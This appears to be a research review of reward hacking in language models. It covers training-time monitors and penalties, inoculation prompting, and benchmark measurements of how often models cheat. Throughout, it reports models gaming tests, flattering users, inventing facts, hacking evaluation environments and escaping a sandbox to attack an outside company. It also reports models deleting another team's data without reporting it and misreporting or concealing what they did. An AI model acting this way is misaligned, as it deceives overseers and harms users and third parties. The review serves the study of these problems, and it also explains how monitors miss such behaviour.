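In Wong and colleagues' medical task, a patient asks a question and suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The model receives a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the patient is wrong. The smaller reward imitates a grader who favours flattering answers.

Always agreeing with the patient therefore earns 0.75 on average. A model that could diagnose every case would earn 1, but a model that is right only half the time earns more by agreeing than by diagnosing. Qwen3-4B learned to agree instead of diagnosing, even though the reward always favoured the correct answer.

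In a third task, the model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for accuracy and for including more facts. It learned to invent facts because the added detail raised the reward more than the inaccuracy lowered it.

Wong and colleagues first tried simple penalties in both tasks. They then made the monitors flag more rollouts and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge or, with the probe, discarded rollouts instead of penalising them. The table shows how much the improved versions reduced exploitation compared with no monitor.

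| Task | Monitor | Effect of the simple version | Reduction with the improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | None | 22.4 percentage points |
| Medical questions | Judge | Some reduction | 23.2 percentage points |
| Biographies | Probe | None | 9 percentage points |
| Biographies | Judge | None | 86.2 percentage points |

In the medical task, both improved monitors reduced flattery to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, and the judge did so without lowering performance. The probe did poorly on biographies because it caught only about 30% of the exploits that appeared in training, compared with 68% in the data it learned from. When used with the probe, easier problems and discarding made the biographies slightly worse.

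These monitors read only the model's answers or its activations while it produced them. Training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions, so Anthropic tries to keep that reasoning out of training. In 2026, Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning in some runs, and it added technical safeguards.

### Discounting shortcuts

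Wu and Tang also monitor the model's activations, but they built their monitor without any examples of exploitation. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on topics other than programming. In one pair, the first sentence describes somebody who closes support tickets without fixing anything because a metric counts closures, and the second describes somebody who fixes the underlying problem. The average difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction. A rollout gets a high shortcut score if its activations point in that direction.

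The trainer then compares each score with the others in its GRPO group. If a rollout's score is z standard deviations above the average, its reward r becomes

r′ = r · (1 − α · σ(z))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in PAR and α sets the strength. Rollouts with below-average scores keep their full reward. This happens before GRPO calculates the advantages, so that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't undo it.

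The discount Wu and Tang describe is really a penalty at the strength they chose. Suppose an exploit earns 3.5 and has a shortcut score one standard deviation above average, so σ(z) is 0.73. Its reward falls to 0.94 with α = 1 and to −1.62 with α = 2. Raising α from 1 to 2 cut exploitation in Phi-4-mini from 84.0% to 24.9%, which suggests that making the reward negative caused the improvement.

The table compares the method with alternatives. Wu and Tang measured exploitation with the loophole open and honest solutions with it closed.

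| Method | Phi-4-mini: exploits | Phi-4-mini: solves | Llama-3.2-3B: exploits | Llama-3.2-3B: solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Blocking the shortcut direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Subtracting a penalty based on the shortcut score | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
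| Multiplying the reward, as above | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Training without the loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Multiplying the reward by a penalty works better than subtracting a penalty because it reduces the highest rewards most, and the rollouts with those rewards drive the policy towards the exploit. Multiplying reduced exploitation from 79.0% to 18.1% in one Qwen3 model and from 75.2% to 16.0% in another.

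Comparing scores within a group has drawbacks. If every program in a group is an exploit, those with below-average scores keep their full reward, and if none are, correct programs with above-average scores lose theirs. The second problem seems to have been mild in practice, because the method lowered Phi-4-mini's success rate only from 15.2% to 15.0% in an environment without a loophole. Even the best result leaves far more exploitation than closing the loophole would. Wu and Tang acknowledge that stopping a model from editing its tests is generally simpler, and they use this loophole because it makes exploitation easy to measure.

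### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach to a penalty. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe it as changing the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer identifies a behaviour that training might wrongly reinforce, such as writing code that works only for the visible tests.
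2. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits it, for example "hard-code the solution to pass the tests".
3. Training proceeds as usual, with the same reward or the same examples.
4. The developer removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

MacDiarmid and colleagues used this method in Anthropic's coding environments. According to The Decoder, prompts that allowed cheating greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while prompts that strictly forbade cheating made it worse. The instructions did not remove the loopholes, so a model told not to cheat could still earn a high reward by cheating, and it then learned to disobey as well as to cheat.

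One explanation of why inoculation works is that cheating with permission isn't evidence of dishonesty, so training a model on it is less likely to make the model dishonest in other situations.

Wichers and colleagues propose another explanation, that the instruction reduces how much the model has to change during training. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward favours special-casing tests in 90% of programs, and that the model initially does so in 5%. Training then has to raise the rate by 85 percentage points, but if an instruction already raises it to 80%, training has to add only 10. In the simplest case, the same change carries over to prompts without the instruction, so the model special-cases tests 15% of the time instead of 90%. If this explanation is right, instructions that draw out more of the bad behaviour before training should leave less of it afterwards, and Wichers and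 colleagues confirmed that they do. Developers can therefore compare many instructions without training a model with each one.

It also predicts when inoculation will fail. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), inoculation prompts often did not elicit the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings and had more success when they told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". An exploit that a model has never seen poses a similar problem, because nobody can write an instruction for it in advance.

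In *Countdown-Code*, instructions to cheat reduced exploitation faster than penalties did, but the true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered, while penalties preserved it. One likely reason is that a model told to cheat does so in its rollouts and gets less practice at honest solutions. In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised training on fixed examples, the instruction also changes which rollouts the model learns from.

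### Misbehaviour that returns with the right prompt

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests a third, less reassuring explanation of inoculation, in which the method ties the bad behaviour to prompts outside normal use. If so, the model has still learned the behaviour, and a prompt that resembles the training instruction could bring it back.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that this happens. They trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well by default, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back. Telling them that they write insecure code, or even secure code, also brought it back to some extent.

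Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and also found it with harmless prompts. A GPT-4.1 model trained with the same "malicious, evil" instruction sometimes misbehaved when told to be honest and direct. The prompts alone were not the cause, because they did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

Another experiment used examples that lead a model to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question asks for answers in a particular format. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, this suppressed the persona when the instruction was absent. When the instruction was restored, the models gave the name nearly 100% of the time, so inoculation made the behaviour rarer by default but more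 reliable under that instruction. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates. Results varied greatly between models, and a differently worded inoculation left a much smaller gap.

Other common remedies have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues tested two of them on GPT-4o and measured the share of misaligned answers to general questions. The second column shows this share when a prompt asked for answers in a code-like format.

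| Training | Ordinary prompt | Code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing in good examples hid the problem almost completely from ordinary tests, even when those examples made up only a tenth of the data. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw a similar pattern after RLHF, when their model behaved well in chat but not in coding tasks. Training on good examples afterwards, rather than mixing them in, did much more to remove the problem.

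All of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments used supervised training, often on answers written by another model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which may matter. They tested this by training GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. When the instruction was present, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Training on its own answers also meant that prompts similar or opposite to the instruction no longer had any effect. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

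*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses the model's activations to predict which prompts are likely to bring the behaviour back. The prompts that did so most strongly produced activations closest to those produced by the inoculation instruction. This fits the view that inoculation ties the behaviour to a context. It also explains how an instruction with the opposite meaning can bring the behaviour back, since "never adopt" and "adopt" instructions share a subject and most of their words.

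Dubiński and colleagues still consider inoculation useful because it often removes misbehaviour under ordinary prompts and can make it rarer under other prompts. But developers who use it have to test the model with prompts that resemble the training environments, including their formats and instructions. Coding agents receive such prompts in their normal work.

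## How often current models exploit rewards

An exploitation rate is the share of rollouts in which a model cheats on its task. Recent studies of finished models report rates from under 1% to 94%. The studies used different models, but also different tasks, instructions, software for letting the model act, and methods for deciding what counts as cheating. Finished models receive no reward during a test, so these studies measure cheating that training may have taught, rather than exploitation of the training reward itself.

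### What goes into a rate

An agent's rollout can run to more than a million characters, so researchers often use a language model to look for cheating. Let p be the true exploitation rate, R the share of exploits that this detector catches and f the share of honest rollouts that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = R · p + f · (1 − p)

Suppose the detector catches 70% of exploits and wrongly flags 2% of honest rollouts. A model that cheats 1% of the time gets a measured rate of 2.7%, and most of the flags are false alarms. A model that cheats 50% of the time gets a measured rate of 36%. The detector overstates the low rate and understates the high one, so the two models look more alike than they are.

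Detectors are still unreliable at finding cheating in long rollouts. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test that Meta built from 169 rollouts by agents doing AI research. In 41 of them the agent cheated on its own, and in the other 128 the researchers inserted the cheating. A rollout contains 264 commands on average, and typically only one of them is a cheat. The best detector, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100 at finding these commands, and all but one of the others scored below 53. Finding the exact command is harder than deciding whether a rollout contains any cheating, so these models may be better at estimating how often agents cheat than their scores suggest.

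Some benchmarks can detect exploits without a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The 2025 benchmark ImpossibleBench gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. No honest solution can pass, so every pass is an exploit. Both benchmarks give a clear count, but only of the kinds of exploit their designers set up.

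The reported rate of cheating also depends on whether researchers count it as a share of all attempts or only of passes. For *Every Model Cheats*, the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary prompt, models passed in 41.5% of attempts and did so without cheating in 26.1%. Passes that involved cheating therefore made up about 15% of all attempts and 37% of passes. A broader measure of cheating, which presumably includes failed attempts to cheat, was 33.0%.

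Earlier audits of the same benchmark, Cybench, had found far less cheating. The US standards agency NIST reported it in 0.3% of its logs, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Those audits covered different runs, so the choice of detector may not explain the whole gap.

### Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of rollouts in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

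| Model | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

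With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others has a rate of 4%. A model that cheats only in one-fifth of the rollouts for a single scenario has a rate of 0.8%. Adding or removing one scenario could therefore change the order at the top. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the gap between 4% and 60% is far too large to be due to chance.

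Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than attempts to fool a scorer. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to free up space in a shared storage area. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The agent cheated in the sense that it met its target by crossing a boundary, but many researchers would call this carelessness or overreach. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

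A model's exploitation rate depends on the tasks used to measure it. The two Claude models that tie here differ on another benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used honeypots, which are tasks with a deliberately tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of rollouts and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

### Tests of cheating on hard technical tasks

Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

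METR normally summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's cheating.

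| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure probably underestimates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR without data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting estimates a robust measurement.

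The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden sequence of characters by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't part of the task, or probed the evaluation software in case it leaked the answer.

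AISI used a language model to detect cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The rates include failed attempts as well as successful ones. Staff also read the transcripts before AISI publishes any capability score, and as far as it knows, no undetected cheat has inflated those scores.

Asking the models was a poor substitute for monitoring because they did not reliably admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much more useful, since it often did not mention the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

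### Instructions and the example of other agents

In Dreadnode's study, clearer instructions reduced cheating but did not end it. The researchers first told models to solve each task legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. A stricter prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Under the strictest prompt, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Models also changed their methods, searching the web less and probing the test's infrastructure more.

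Some of the fall from 33.0% to 8.5% probably came from clearing up a misunderstanding, since a model with web access may not realise that looking something up is against the rules. The remaining 8.5% is therefore better evidence of deliberate rule-breaking than the original figure. The strict prompt seemed to increase cheating in four models, but each model made only 23 attempts per prompt, so one extra cheat raises its rate by more than four percentage points.

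A prompt can forbid only the exploits that its author thinks of. Efroni's benchmark varies how much the prompt reveals about a loophole to test whether general instructions also prevent exploits that nobody anticipated.

Other agents can influence whether an agent cheats more than its instructions do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work and knew that anything that passed the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

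Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Cheating also carried over to new problems. When agents started a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% for those that had previously seen a cheat succeed and 32% for those whose earlier record had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

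Telling agents that passing work will be accepted comes close to giving them permission to cheat, so the 33% may be a poor guide to how often they cheat under stricter instructions. The comparisons between groups are more informative because the agents had the same task and differed only in what they had seen. These comparisons suggest that single-agent tests, which most benchmarks use, can greatly underestimate how often the same models cheat in a team.

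### Difficulty and capability

A model that can't do a task honestly has more to gain from cheating. For example, Palisade Research told models to win a game of chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the position. It never won by ordinary play. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

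AISI created a similar situation when it misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for ways to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

Neither case shows how much of the cheating was due to difficulty, because neither included an easier version of the task. Wong and colleagues did vary the difficulty of training problems, and fewer runs ended in exploitation when the problems were easier, as the earlier worked example would suggest.

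Difficulty may also explain why studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Suppose that a model tries a task honestly first, succeeds with probability h, and after a failure finds and uses an exploit with probability e. Its exploitation rate is then

(1 − h) · e

| Model | h on ordinary tasks | e | Rate on ordinary tasks | Rate on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.2 | 0.3 | 24% | 30% |
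| Stronger | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20% | 50% |

In this example, the stronger model is better at finding exploits but needs them less often, so it cheats less than the weaker model on ordinary tasks and much more on impossible ones. Researchers who tested only ordinary tasks would therefore disagree with those who tested only impossible ones about which model cheats more.

Published results differ on whether newer or more capable models exploit rewards more often. o3 hacked chess games more often than o1-preview did. In Gray Swan's tests, newer models often have lower rates than older ones from the same company: Opus 5.5's rate is less than a third of Opus 5's, and the Gemini 4 models range from 8.0% to 19.5%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating. It concludes that a developer's training methods, including training meant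 to align the model with people's intentions, have a large effect.

A comparison across companies can't separate that effect from capability, since each company's models differ in both. Cheating may do more harm as models improve, even if its rate stays constant. AISI expects more capable models to find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more damaging when they work.

### What a low rate proves

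Part of the uncertainty about a low rate is statistical. If a model never cheats in 125 independent rollouts, its true rate could be as high as 2.4% at 95% confidence. Repeated runs of the same scenario are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A trivial shortcut and a serious attack also count equally toward a rate of exploitation. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

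There is little systematic evidence about how often models exploit rewards in ordinary use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, draws on a database of 3,607 public complaints about AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An automatic classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, including some that it also placed in other categories, and far more as overeagerness. Nobody has verified the complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks went well or how many cheats users missed, so the database can't provide a rate of reward hacking.

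A model may behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In one of peralice's honeypots, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of rollouts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

If Fable 5.2 can recognise benchmarks without being told, it may be less honest in ordinary work than its benchmark results indicate. But the added sentence could also have worked as an instruction, by making clear that the exercise was about honesty. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

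The same tests showed that a detector's correct flags can look like false alarms. Fable 5.2's rate was close to zero in most environments, and peralice at first dismissed the few flagged rollouts because the model's explanations sounded reasonable. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers it used, in ways that changed what its solutions did.

Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for awareness of tests inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed. A model that suspects a test might become more honest, or it might take an artificial scenario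 less seriously, and the 43% figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, and the cheating was easy to see, which suggests that worse tendencies would also have been visible. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

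### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Researchers can test whether a model's good behaviour depends on the grader by changing what the model believes about its grader. Højmark and colleagues did this in July 2026 to measure reward-seeking, the tendency to act on beliefs about what a grader rewards.

Models may distrust a claim that appears in a prompt, so the researchers introduced the beliefs through training instead. They wrote synthetic academic papers, news articles and textbooks that presented a claim about graders as true, then trained the model further on them. In a simple case, the claim concerned programming style. Python programmers can build a list with an ordinary loop or a compact expression called a list comprehension, and the choice is mostly a matter of taste.

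Changing one belief would not be enough. If a model learned that graders like comprehensions and began to write more of them, it might have inferred that users like them too, or the documents might just have made comprehensions more familiar. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader rewards comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

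grader gap = C₁ − C₂

where C₁ is how often the first copy writes comprehensions and C₂ is how often the second does. If the first copy writes them 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is +60 points and the model sides with the grader. If it sided with the leadership, the gap would be negative. Greater familiarity would raise both rates and leave the gap near zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed comparatively small. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

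The next tests measured honesty rather than style. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, even though it needed that tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
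| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Compared with the earlier checkpoint, the late one broke its promise less often when it believed honesty earned the reward, but more than twice as often when it believed the opposite. A safety test that the model expected to reward honesty would therefore have made the late checkpoint look more trustworthy. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

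To check the measure, the researchers applied it to models whose tendencies they already knew. The average gap on comprehensions for gpt-oss-120b, an open model, rose from 33 to 86 points after another group trained it to exploit rewards. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to exploit rewards less strongly. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks the measure correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

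This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose honesty depends on the grader, but it doesn't show how common such models are. The o3 checkpoints came from a single run and lacked the safety training that a released model receives. There are no comparable figures here for the models at the top of Gray Swan's table. Safety training might remove the tendency, or it might only teach the model that graders now reward honesty.

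### What developers credit for lower rates

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it prevents misbehaviour mainly through alignment, which means training the model to behave as intended, and uses monitoring to learn what still needs fixing. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its internal use, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. These tasks are closer to real work than a honeypot is, but the flags cover more than reward exploitation, and OpenAI lists awareness of evaluations as a limit on its results.

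Comparing two models also can't show which change in training made the difference. This limitation applies to Anthropic's claim that much of the improvement came from removing exploitable environments from training. Its experiment with 80 such environments did not test how much removing them improved its released models.

Researchers have run controlled comparisons of penalties, filtering and inoculation prompting, but mostly on small models or on models deliberately taught to cheat. Testing a developer's explanation would require two training runs of a leading model that differ only in the remedy, followed by tests like the contrastive one, in which the model can't do well just by guessing what the grader wants.
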